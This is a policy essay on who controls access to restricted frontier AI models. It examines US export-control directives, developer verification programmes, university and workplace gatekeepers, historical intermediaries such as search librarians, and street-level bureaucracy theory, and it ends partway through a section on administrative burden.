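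The companies have made the most visible changes since September. Anthropic's published rules involve the government only in the top tier, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon first through its own Fairwind Program.

### Who decided, and on what authority?

| Decision | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: no foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence | Commerce Secretary | Export-control law |
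| 26 June: Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions | Commerce Secretary | Exemption from the licence |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 for about 20 customers | OpenAI, with government approval | Request from two White House offices |
| From August: early access for trusted partners | Developers and officials together | Voluntary framework under the June order |

Lutnick's June directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal.

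Using an export control to restrict access to an AI model was new. The law firm Mayer Brown examines the two provisions behind it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

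But Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions whether access to a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for extending such a rule to every foreign person worldwide.

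Because the government used export controls, which depend on who receives something and where, the directive divided users by nationality. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is a competent or honest defender. The directive required a licence for a Canadian engineer fixing hospital software but not for an American criminal. This problem did not show because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, but a company able to check nationality would have had to apply the rule as written.

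The criteria for choosing institutions were also unclear. Anthropic said the organisations approved on 26 June operate and defend critical infrastructure, but that doesn't explain why one power company might be approved and another might not.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his criteria, his technical evidence and the name of whoever would decide on restoring access. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard. That question mattered more four days later, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos but met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). There could be a good reason for the difference, such as who could use each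 model, but officials hadn't published a standard to check it against.

### Was cooperation voluntary?

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. The official said that meetings and tests were voluntary and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". But two sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models, and one of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts.

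The official account is accurate about the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing. It doesn't fit the directive to Anthropic, which Spencer Fane describes as backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI received only a request, but Anthropic's models were offline at the time. OpenAI called limited access a "short-term step" and the strongest path to a broad release, which suggests it thought refusing would delay the release more than agreeing would.

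So OpenAI probably had a legal right to refuse but a strong practical reason to comply. The prediction about future rollouts is harder to assess. By December, Anthropic and Google were publicly running their own programmes for most restricted users, which suggests that the government either never began routinely approving every partner or did so out of public view.

### Should officials approve users?

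Officials may know things about an applicant that an AI company can't find out. Before the 26 June decision, the US government worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. An identity check can confirm that such a firm exists and employs real engineers, but it would probably not uncover secret ties to a foreign intelligence service. It isn't clear from public reports whether the concern was justified, but an intelligence agency could help answer that kind of question.

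Officials also have public duties that companies don't. The June order directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A company might overlook these organisations because they may bring in little revenue and be unlikely to meet a strict access standard. Decisions about national security also arguably belong with a government that voters can remove.

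Even some critics of the June directive accept part of this argument. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. As RUSI points out, the EU's AI Office can already demand access to models for evaluation under published law, so a government can exercise authority over AI without keeping its criteria secret.

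OpenAI objects that government approval keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including security defenders and partners abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that CEO Sam Altman told employees the arrangement wasn't a sustainable long-term approach. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in selling GPT-5.6 sooner. Still, the delay does harm defenders, who can't use the model to find flaws while they wait.

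On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, responded that other countries wouldn't follow American rules if the US slowed itself down, ChinaTechNews reported. The delays up to then had been fairly short, 18 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6, so they can't explain much of Moonshot's progress. His argument would be stronger against a routine system in which every new model spent 30 days with the government and then more time with trusted partners.

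Officials could also play favourites. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly granting the Republican National Committee early access before an election while excluding its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this happened. Companies can play favourites too, but a president can pressure several developers at once. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of the company's models, which made it harder to trust that its decisions about Anthropic's customers were impartial. Published criteria would help, because a rejected organisation could compare itself with those that were approved.

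### What would Congress put in its place?

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act began as a House bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. In response to the June decisions, Obernolte had signed the letter to Lutnick and Trahan had criticised "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Their July version required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.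 Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The June order expressly doesn't authorise this kind of requirement, but under the Act companies would at least know they faced one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

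If the government had the legal power to block a model, it would have an alternative to stretching export controls, but it would still have to be decided who should use a model that is too risky for the public but useful to defenders. In June that choice meant picking about 20 customers for one model and just over 100 institutions for another. A regulator could publish a clear safety threshold and still choose these early users privately, unless the law also required it to publish its criteria for choosing them.

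## Who decides inside the organisations that have access?

Developers and officials mostly approve organisations, and someone inside each organisation then decides which staff or students may use the model. Antonio (2026), in *Community intermediary strategies and tactics to close digital divides*, distinguishes access, the ability to obtain a technology, from use, the ability to apply it to a particular purpose. Even after a developer grants access, a person's ability to use the model often depends on a colleague.

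### From an award to permitted use

The most detailed evidence on who decides comes from universities. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines programmes that give academics AI seats, credits or computing time. Most offer ordinary models rather than restricted capabilities, although the study also covers Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Lavinda, a chemist, collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. She kept the ten that offered frontier models or computing for AI, were meant for academic or non-profit researchers, published their terms openly, and were taking applications or planned to. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of these, universities or a consortium ran three, and a US public agency ran one. Two AI-assisted passes then coded every programme against the same ten-item codebook, each without access to the other's answers.

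She found only three hidden entry conditions across all ten programmes on each pass, so her hypothesis that there would be many failed. She counted a condition as hidden if the procedure required it, the eligibility criteria didn't mention it, and a researcher couldn't meet it alone. Nine of the programmes stated at least one eligibility criterion openly. The test covered only public documents, so it would have missed conditions that applicants discover later.

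The gaps were in what happens after the award:

- Six programmes didn't state how long access lasts.
- Five didn't say who is liable for use and for the people an awardee adds, or seven according to the other pass.
- Seven reported no measure of use or results.
- Eight or nine, depending on the pass, didn't establish a clear route from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution.

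Lavinda concludes that the terms often leave out who may authorise use by a group. She doesn't count this separately, and her closest figures are those on liability and the route to use. The route-to-use figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it combines confirmed, possible and unclear obstacles. One pass confirmed an obstacle in a single programme and the other confirmed none. Their results matched for only five of the ten programmes. The study is therefore good evidence that the terms are vague about authorising group use, but much weaker evidence that universities usually block it.

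Her second study follows her own case. She had received a workspace with 25 seats, and the developer's terms let her add researchers from her lab. But her university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted information, and what approval they would need. The system opened a ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had given her a substantive answer, asked for documents or told her who was responsible for deciding.

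Eighteen days isn't very long for a university to review a product, Lavinda was both the researcher and the person waiting, and one case can't establish how common the problem is. But the case shows how a gatekeeper can delay access without refusing it, perhaps without realising that the decision is theirs. The developer could count 25 seats as awarded and the university could count a request as received while the students still had no permission.

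Equal awards can lead to unequal use when some institutions take longer to approve access. Suppose two labs each receive 25 seats for a year. One lab's university already has a contract with the developer and an official who approves AI tools, so the students start within a week. At the other, the researcher has to find out who can decide, and approval takes four months. The second lab loses a third of its award, but the developer's records show two identical awards. The same delay would take up a larger share of a shorter award, such as two thirds of a high-risk approval in Anthropic's life sciences programme, which lasts about six months.

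A developer could choose recipients fairly and still favour universities with more administrative staff. Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes, whether the institution has cleared the work and whether it continues after, say, 90 days. Universities could publish who decides, what evidence they need and how soon they will reply. The University of Maryland already documents several routes to Claude and notes where it offers no central support.

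### The administrator's choices

Once a company has trusted access, an administrator usually decides who inside it can use that access. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the administrator's discretion depends partly on the type of account. On a Team plan, approval applies to every user, so the administrator doesn't choose individuals. On an Enterprise plan, an owner creates a custom role and chooses which groups receive it. On the Claude Console, the developer platform, an administrator turns on access for a particular workspace and adds people to it.

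Anthropic advises treating each of these grants like any other privileged access. It suggests Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked at the tier below, Red Team Access for testers and researchers who develop attacks, and Defense Access for the rest of the security team and other employees who do security or "security-adjacent" work. It advises against giving access to anyone else. In the two higher tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application, but they don't have to ask Anthropic about each person.

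Administrators therefore have the most discretion in the lowest tier, which has no default limit on users. A programmer who occasionally checks whether a bug is exploitable does security-adjacent work by most definitions. One administrator might include every programmer in the company and another only the security team, and both would be following the advice.

The main difficulty in the higher tiers is the limited number of seats. Every administrator of a Console organisation takes up a seat, even if they never test anything. A firm with 25 seats and five administrators has 20 left for testers, so it may have to remove somebody's administrator rights or leave a tester out. A firm with 90 testers and 75 seats could give priority to senior staff or the most urgent contracts, or rotate seats between projects. Anthropic's instructions don't cover this choice.

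There seems to be no published data on how administrators choose. They are better placed than a reviewer at an AI company in some ways, since they know what their colleagues do and can take just minutes to add someone who was left out by mistake. But they may also favour colleagues they like. Their incentives probably lead them to give access to too few people. Going over the limit suspends access in every workspace, and misuse by one employee could lead to the firm losing its approval, whereas the administrator loses little when a colleague has to work without the model.

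### Putting requests to a model for someone else

Some people benefit from a restricted model without using it. The customers of a managed service get reviewed results from a security firm, but never prompt Claude or see its raw output. A firm that serves customers without Anthropic's approval can lose its place in the programme.

Managed services of this kind are new, so there is little evidence about how well they serve customers. But researchers have studied two older arrangements in which one person operated a system for another.

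### Librarians who searched databases for clients

Mischo and DeSart report in *An End User Search Service with Customized Interface Software* that libraries began offering online databases of publications in the late 1960s, and that for years trained intermediaries did nearly all the searching. Deschatelets cites an estimate of 89% in *Le rôle de l'intermédiaire humain dans l'interface système-usager des systèmes bibliographiques ordinolingues*. In the early years of the US National Library of Medicine's database, users sent requests to specialists and waited three to four weeks for results, according to Speaker (2018) in *An historical overview of the National Network of Libraries of Medicine, 1985–2015*. The wait was long partly because the computer ran searches in batches.

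The librarians' skill improved search results. In a trial from about 1990, McKibbon, Haynes and colleagues let clinicians search the medical literature themselves. The clinicians' first searches found a smaller share of the relevant papers than librarians' searches did, and more of what they found was irrelevant.

Librarians also helped clients work out what to ask. Spink and Saracevic (1997), in *Interaction in Information Retrieval*, filmed 40 academics working with four professional searchers on real questions that the academics had written down beforehand. Only 38% of the 593 search terms came from the written questions. The other 62% emerged while the academic and the searcher talked and searched. The searchers contributed 9% of all terms from their own knowledge, and the academics came up with 23% during the conversation. Much of the searchers' value may therefore have come from getting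 clients to explain their problems, although the study had no comparison group of academics working alone.

Without that conversation, the result depended heavily on who did the search. In *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap*, Saracevic and Kantor (1988) gave each of 40 written questions to five experienced searchers, who worked from the text alone. The searchers were all competent, but they interpreted the same question differently. On average, two searchers with the same question shared 27% of their search terms and 17% of the items they retrieved.

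The same study tested how hearing from the client affected searches. Searches that used only the words of the written question found 18% of the relevant items on average. The average was 32% for searches based on a recording of the client describing the problem and what they wanted the information for.

If security work is similar, two firms with the same written brief could look for flaws in quite different places, and a customer who hired only one wouldn't know what the other would have found. A customer should probably explain what it is worried about instead of just sending a list of systems to test.

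Clients and intermediaries can also reduce misunderstanding by working side by side. The doctoral thesis *Towards An Optimal Level Of Participation Of The Intermediary* compared 102 searches that clients did alone, delegated to an intermediary or did together with one. Delegated searches were the most effective, but clients were most satisfied with the relevance of the results after joint searches, and most satisfied overall after searching alone. A managed service has to be closer to delegation, because a customer who sat beside the tester would see the model's raw output.

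Questions that clients never brought to a librarian are harder to study because they left no record. The nearest evidence is a study by Haynes, Ramsden and colleagues of clinicians who had to pay for searches after a period of free use. Only 48% of the less frequent searchers among them did any searches, compared with 85% of those who didn't pay. Paid searches were no more likely than free ones to affect a clinical decision, which suggests that the fee deterred useful searches as well as idle ones. Customers usually pay for a managed service too, so they may save it for questions they already know are important.

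### Borrowed phones in Bangalore

Librarians were professionals with a formal role, but people also operate technology for each other informally. Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010), in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*, studied this in two slums in Bangalore, India. They describe three forms of it:

- In surrogate usage, the intermediary does everything and the other person may never touch the device.
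- In proximate enabling, the intermediary operates the device so that the other person can use it.
- In proximate translation, the other person can operate the device but needs someone to explain what it shows.

*Production of Use* (Sambasivan, 2012) describes the fieldwork, which involved 22 domestic workers and 110 hours of interviews and visits. A call-centre worker looked up cricket scores at her office for her brother, who had no computer. A woman who had never been to school got her employer to find her daughter's number in a mobile phone and dial it. Another woman had her 12-year-old daughter read her a text message in English.

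These helpers provided equipment as well as skill. Only eight of the 22 women owned a phone, compared with 18 of their husbands, so borrowing let many more people benefit from each phone. The women chose different helpers for different tasks and often gave childcare or food in return.

But people who relied on others to make their calls gave up some privacy. One 65-year-old woman let her grandson or daughter dial her relatives but wouldn't ask her neighbour, who might overhear and spread rumours. A managed-service customer also gives up privacy, because it has to let outsiders look for its weaknesses. Its data probably ends up in Anthropic's storage too, since the programme requires data retention and the exemption covers only a member's internal work.

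People delayed some requests and never made others. A woman who needed help to play DVDs waited when the two families she trusted were away, and the call-centre worker's sister said she wouldn't ask anyone else to look up film releases. Neither request was urgent, but the same reluctance could matter more with an embarrassing medical question. When a worker at a local charity looked up reproductive problems for women in the community, she printed the pages and read them out. This preserved more of the information than repeating it from memory would have, but the women still depended on her choice of pages.

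The fieldwork was small, and Sambasivan met the women through a charity, so it can't show how often any of this happens. It also describes help between neighbours and relatives, who have no contract and may gossip. A security firm has professional duties and a reputation to protect, which should make it more discreet.

The Bangalore helpers sometimes taught people to manage without them. The woman with the DVD player watched a 10-year-old boy use a disc's menu, memorised the buttons and pressed them in the same order afterwards. Others learned nothing. A 25-year-old man fixed his neighbours' television reception without telling them how, because he thought an explanation might confuse them. Managed-service customers can't watch the model at work, so unless the firm explains its methods, they will find it hard to check the results or ask better questions next time.

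## Why do written rules leave gatekeepers with discretion?

Company reviewers, government officials and workplace administrators all work under written rules but still have discretion. Some of it comes from loose wording, such as Anthropic's advice that administrators can include people who do "security-adjacent" work. Research on public services suggests that better drafting would remove only part of the discretion, because much of it comes from the conditions in which people apply the rules.

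### Lipsky's theory of frontline work

Lipsky gave the best-known account of those conditions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, revised 2010). He argued that police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges behave in similar ways because their jobs put them under similar pressures.

Gatekeepers rarely have enough time or staff for their cases. An observer of one American court found that it dealt with 72% of cases in a minute or less. Hiring more people helps less than managers hope, because demand tends to grow with supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where new lanes attracted more drivers until the traffic jams returned. When Boston opened neighbourhood branches of its city hall, complaints requesting city services rose by a third.

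The goals also conflict. A welfare office has to support poor people while reducing their dependence on support. Legislators often leave such conflicts for the agency to settle, so a caseworker may have to weigh the two goals for each applicant.

Managers can't easily tell whether a worker weighed the relevant considerations well. A training programme that finds jobs for 40% of its trainees could be excellent or poor, depending on how employable the trainees were at the start. Agencies therefore track what they can count, and staff change their behaviour to improve those figures. Police officers, for example, can meet a quota of traffic tickets in one day, or make serious crime appear to fall by recording burglaries as lesser thefts.

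Clients of agencies such as welfare offices usually can't go elsewhere, so the agency loses little by treating them badly. If one client gives up, another is waiting. Clients still have some influence, because staff need their cooperation and have to spend time on their complaints and appeals.

Workers cope with all this by developing routines, and Lipsky's central claim is that these routines become the policy people actually experience. A legal-aid lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients may be working on only a dozen of their cases. The other clients wait, and in practice that is the programme's policy for them, although no legislature decided it. Managers often tolerate shortcuts that break official policy because the office couldn't get through its work without them.

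Lipsky based his theory on American city services in the 1960s and 1970s. It explains why people in very different jobs behave in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how much each pressure contributes.

### How adding rules can add discretion

Writing more rules doesn't necessarily remove discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones consistently. Police officers couldn't make an arrest for every offence they saw, so they had to choose which laws to enforce.

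In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris (2004) argue that new rules can even create discretion, because someone has to decide which rule applies. They give the example of a person with mental health problems who refuses to go into hospital. A British social worker could treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which might bring in the Mental Health Act. The social worker could also treat it as a criticism of the hospital and a request for help at home, which falls under community care law. Even if both laws are clear, the social worker still has to decide which description of the patient is right.

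Strict thresholds can also leave gatekeepers with discretion. Evans and Harris cite research on care for older people in which tight eligibility criteria gave assessors a reason to rate clients as needy enough to qualify, which may explain why so many were rated "high need". The assessors could choose how to describe each client even though they couldn't change the threshold.

The social work scholar David Howe argued in 1991 that social workers had discretion only over the style of their work, because managers had used procedures to take control of whatever they cared about. Evans and Harris reply that style can matter a great deal to the client, for whom the choice of care home may be more important than the ruling that they qualify for one. They also cite a study in which three social work teams in one local authority had no common approach to deciding who got an assessment, despite central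 and local guidance. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that guidance doesn't guarantee uniform decisions.

Rules can still reduce discretion. Lipsky says gun permit applications involve little discretion, and checking a firm's CREST accreditation is similar. Extra rules are more likely to add discretion when they overlap or contain terms that someone has to interpret.

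Vague rules can also be useful to the people in charge. Evans and Harris describe how politicians and managers can leave awkward refusals to frontline staff, then blame those staff if a decision causes a scandal. Anthropic tells applicants that eligibility may depend on the legal and regulatory environment an organisation works in, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Many governments have some power to compel companies, so a reviewer could apply this criterion narrowly or very broadly. There's no evidence that Anthropic left the criterion open to avoid blame, and listing every troubling law in every country would be difficult.

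### Responding to the person instead of the policy

Lipsky explains discretion mainly through pressure at work. Maynard-Moody and Musheno, in *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), put more weight on moral judgement. The frontline workers they studied explained their decisions more by what they thought was right for the person in front of them than by the policy they were carrying out. Maynard-Moody and Musheno call this the citizen-agent narrative. They contrast it with the state-agent narrative, in which a worker applies the law and discretion is a problem for managers to control. A newer edition adds a knowledge-agent narrative, which emphasises what workers learn from their profession and from experience.

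The two theories lead to different expectations about reform. If workload causes most of the trouble, smaller caseloads should make decisions more careful and closer to official policy. But if workers are judging character, extra time might just let them judge it more thoroughly.

The evidence for the moral account comes from 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors in two US states between 1996 and 1999. According to the archived description of the study, *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, the researchers asked each participant for two or three stories in which their sense of fairness had affected a decision. The stories are good evidence of how frontline workers explain their decisions, but they can't show how often moral judgement outweighs policy, because the researchers asked for stories about fairness and didn't choose participants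 at random. People may also prefer to remember making a decision because it was fair, rather than because it was the quickest way to clear a queue.

Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2015), in *‘Playing the rules’*, object to "discretion" as the main way of studying frontline work because it leaves out much of what shapes a worker's judgement. But they stress that workers can't shed the responsibility that comes with power over others, and they don't think workers ignore the rules. An earlier article, *Social Equities and Inequities in Practice* (2012), describes frontline workers as improvisers who often preserve their institution's norms.

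Both accounts can be true of the same office, as Zacka found during eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency (*When the State Meets the Street*, 2017). On his first day he had to turn away everyone without an appointment. That afternoon a caseworker whose client hadn't shown up told him to send someone in if he thought they needed to see her. This vague instruction made him a gatekeeper. Zacka argues that public services rely on this kind of moral judgement but that the working conditions wear it down, and he felt drawn towards being too sympathetic, too harsh or detached. He also noticed that he could hide how much choice he had by telling people he was just doing his job.

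### Is discretion worth having?

One argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every case. Lipsky points out that police officers can't carry instructions for every confrontation. Similarly, a list of acceptable security credentials will miss some kinds of expertise. A person can notice when a rule that works for most applicants makes no sense for a particular one.

Discretion also allows for mercy. People want courts to treat similar offences alike, but they also want judges to consider the offender's circumstances. *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery* (Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes equality (treating like cases alike) from equity (treating unlike cases differently so that people have equal outcomes). A volunteer software maintainer with no legal department might need help with an application, while a bank would not. Mercy could matter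 even more when a company is deciding whether to withdraw access, since a reviewer could forgive an honest mistake that technically broke the terms.

Rules also leave gatekeepers discretion because they know local facts that the people who wrote the rules don't. A teacher knows which pupil is struggling, and an administrator knows which programmer the security team calls at midnight. Lipsky adds that discretion supports workers' self-respect and gives clients reason to believe that the person they are dealing with can help.

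But gatekeepers who are free to make kind exceptions can also make unfair ones. Lipsky warned that frontline workers may fall back on favouritism, stereotypes or whatever is convenient. Applicants seldom see each other's files, so they can't easily tell when this has happened. Even well-meant exceptions may go mostly to people who know exceptions exist and can ask for one persuasively. In the study of three social work teams, the researchers worried that some staff were using informal judgements defensively, to manage an overwhelming workload.

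Political leaders can also influence discretionary decisions without changing any rule. Lotta, Raaphorst and colleagues report that some Brazilian police officers felt President Bolsonaro had encouraged them to act violently towards groups he treated as adversaries, including teachers and social activists. Approving AI users is a much milder power than policing, but an official who decides case by case could still come under pressure to favour the government's allies.

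Reformers have tended to alternate between limiting discretion and expanding it. Lipsky describes health planners who gave untrained ambulance dispatchers a fixed format for identifying emergencies, while others replaced hospital admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems. Evans and Harris conclude that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself. It probably does the most good when the decision-maker knows something relevant that the rule-writer couldn't have known, and the most harm when the decision-maker has only an impression. By that test, an administrator who has worked with an applicant for years has a better claim to discretion than a company reviewer who has read one paragraph about them.

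### How well does the comparison fit AI access?

Lipsky warned that his analysis fits less well where the working conditions he described are missing. Lawyers in a legal-aid office that let them take only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with a hundred. *Street-Level Bureaucrats* (2020), an encyclopaedia article, also emphasises that discretion varies between services. There seem to be no published observations of AI companies' reviewers at work, so the companies' rules and announcements have to serve as evidence of the reviewers' working conditions.

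Much of the theory fits Anthropic's programme. Anthropic already receives more applications for its middle tier than it has time to review, and a faster process would probably attract more. Its goals also conflict. It aims to get security capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", so one reviewer could stress "widely" and another "responsibly". An earlier version of the programme's rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, invited applications from people whose work had a "legitimate defensive purpose". Writing an attack tool to test your own network has such a purpose, but it's less clear whether selling the tool to strangers does.

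Reviewers' performance is easier to measure than welfare workers' in one respect, because Anthropic generally keeps members' data and can look for misuse after approving someone. But it can't see what a refused applicant would have done with access, so Lipsky's worry about unmeasurable work applies mainly to refusals. Reviewers may therefore hear more about their wrong approvals than their wrong refusals, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

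A city with ten empty flats can house only ten families, but approving one Claude user doesn't usually use up another's place. This weakens comparisons with officials who divide a fixed stock, and it means a company needs a better reason for refusing someone than another applicant's greater need. It weakens comparisons about queues and shortcuts much less, because the shortages Lipsky considered most important were of staff and time. The comparison with a fixed stock still applies to administrators with a limited number of seats, and partly to models short of computing power.

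Refused applicants also have more alternatives than most welfare claimants. They can use the public models, apply to another developer or run an open-weight model. So a refusal does less harm on average, and a company that treats applicants badly could lose them to a competitor. But competition puts little pressure on a company while demand is high, because new applicants replace those who leave, as Lipsky said of clients who give up. The pressure is weaker still where only one or two developers have the capability an applicant needs.

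Reviewers mostly judge documents, whereas Lipsky's officials deal with people face to face. Findings about demeanour, such as the leniency police officers show towards offenders who seem sorry, therefore apply much less well to reviewers. Maynard-Moody and Musheno's account also fits company reviewers less well, because they have nobody in front of them to respond to. It may suit workplace administrators better, since they know their applicants. For company reviewers, studies of how people judge CVs and manuscripts should be a closer guide to bias and inconsistency, since a name, nationality or famous employer is still visible on paper.

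Many of these gatekeepers also work for private companies, which matters much more for their accountability than for explaining their everyday behaviour. Zacka found much the same pressures at a non-profit contractor. But public agencies have to respect norms of due process, and their clients often have a right of appeal. A company may offer neither, and may have a commercial interest in the decision. Evidence that appeals correct mistakes in public services can suggest what companies ought to set up, but it doesn't show that applicants already have this protection.

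The most important difference between AI access and welfare is probably that some applicants for AI access lie in order to hurt other people. Welfare fraud mainly costs money, whereas a criminal with a powerful hacking model could attack a hospital. Checks that would be hard to defend for food stamps may be reasonable for AI access, and a high refusal rate isn't proof of unfairness. Publishing every detail of how reviewers detect fraud could also help the fraudsters. Lessons from welfare about making applications easier therefore need the most care when applied to AI. The danger doesn't excuse inconsistency, though, because a criminal whom one reviewer would refuse could be approved by another.

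### A bug-bounty hunter without a certificate

Suppose a researcher earns her living from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their software. She has worked under the name Quillfish for five years, and companies have accepted 40 of her reports. She has no security certificate, and nothing public connects Quillfish to her legal name. She wants Claude to check whether the flaws she suspects are real and to write exploits that prove the real ones.

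The Cyber Verification Program's rules settle much of her application. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access, which covers checking flaws but not developing exploits. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use, so she doesn't need the extra approval for client work. Her lack of a certificate doesn't matter at this tier. She must show a physical government ID, and if she won't, a reviewer effectively has to refuse her.

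If she agrees to show her passport privately, Anthropic's instructions don't explain what to do when the name on it differs from the name on her good record. Anthropic advises applicants to make sure that the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying, and that their bounty profiles are publicly visible. Her profile is visible, but it is under the name Quillfish. Anthropic presents a matching name as something that speeds up a review, and for Defense Access it asks individuals to describe their work but doesn't list any particular proof of skill.

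One reviewer could ask her to put a code on the Quillfish profile to confirm that she controls it, then approve her. Matching names is meant to connect the evidence to the applicant, and the code does that reasonably well. Anthropic would know her legal identity and could monitor her requests and withdraw her access.

Another reviewer could refuse. Controlling the profile today doesn't prove that she did the work, because people can share or sell accounts. Other pseudonymous researchers may have read the advice about names and not applied, so inventing a private test for her would be unfair to them. She could reapply after seven days with a credit in her legal name, although that would mean giving up her pseudonym.

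Both decisions are defensible, but the first seems better for this tier. Its permissions are limited, and a rule against pseudonyms would exclude many skilled people to prevent a fairly unusual kind of fraud. The second would be stronger if she were asking to develop exploits. Anthropic itself accepts handles in its bug-bounty programme, where it tells researchers to create test accounts with an email alias from the bounty platform HackerOne. Refusing them here wouldn't necessarily be inconsistent, since receiving a report about a flaw is less risky than giving someone a tool for finding more.

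She might then try for the higher tier by registering a one-person company. She couldn't meet the usual requirements for a small testing firm, which include having two certified testers. But a firm with a recent CVE credit in its own name falls under separate requirements, which don't specify how old the firm must be or how many testers it must have. If her new company found one flaw and got the credit, a reviewer would have to decide whether it was a real testing firm or just an individual who had registered a company.

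## How do gatekeepers ration access and choose among applicants?

The bug-bounty hunter may read the requirements for the higher tier and decide that registering a company isn't worth the trouble. Nobody has turned her down, so no count of refused applicants would include her. Gatekeepers ration access whenever the effort of applying keeps people out, whether or not anyone intended it. They also ration it by choosing among the people who apply, and researchers disagree about whom they tend to favour.

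### Rationing without a refusal

Some gatekeepers ration access openly, as when Anthropic publishes its cap of 75 users or a seller shows customers a price. Lipsky described less visible methods in public agencies that charge no fee. These agencies make clients wait, give them little information or make visits unpleasant, and some clients stop coming.

Most of these have equivalents in AI access. A queue formally treats everyone alike, but a testing firm whose contract starts on Monday can't use an approval that arrives a month later. Anthropic lets applicants check their status online, and tells those whose review overruns its target that they don't need to contact support. That saves staff time, but applicants can't easily tell whether a slow review has been forgotten.

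A firm may also have to submit several applications. Approval for one Anthropic organisation doesn't carry over to another, and a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organisations, so a firm whose analysts use one and whose engineers use the other has to apply twice. Each service it offers to customers needs a further application, which it can't edit or withdraw after submitting. These rules probably have sensible administrative reasons, but each probably discourages some applicants.

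Scarce information limits access before people apply, because they can't prepare for conditions they don't know. Firms hoping to become trusted partners under the White House's framework had this problem because the framework was unpublished. Once people have applied, slow replies can hold them up, as when Lavinda's university left her request unanswered for 18 days.

A gatekeeper can also redirect applicants. If a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic tells it that the testing firm should apply instead. This makes sense because the testers would be prompting the model. But freelancers can't apply for that tier, so the referral doesn't help a company whose tester is a freelancer.

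### Three kinds of burden

Administrative burden is the effort, cost and stress of learning about, applying for and keeping access. The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide it into three parts. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and whether you qualify. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, providing documents and meeting conditions. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over your affairs.

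The bug-bounty hunter would face all three. She has to work out which tier covers her work and whether to apply as an individual or a business, a choice that affects the application. She has to prove her identity, and she has to reveal the person behind her pseudonym to a company that is checking whether she is a criminal, which some researchers would find the hardest of the three.

A helpful insider can reduce these burdens. In the roundtable by Raaphorst and colleagues, Einat Lavee describes frontline workers who use their own time to fill in clients' forms or make calls for them. Who gets this help depends on each worker's judgement and circumstances. An AI company's account manager could help a large customer in the same way, but a freelancer on a monthly plan is unlikely to have an account manager.

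### Do burdens screen out the people who need a service least?

Some economists defend tedious applications. In a 1982 model, Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a well-paid person loses more income than a poor one by queuing for a day, so the queue discourages people who could manage without help. But a long form could instead discourage the people who most need the service, because they may be the least able to concentrate and the least confident with paperwork.

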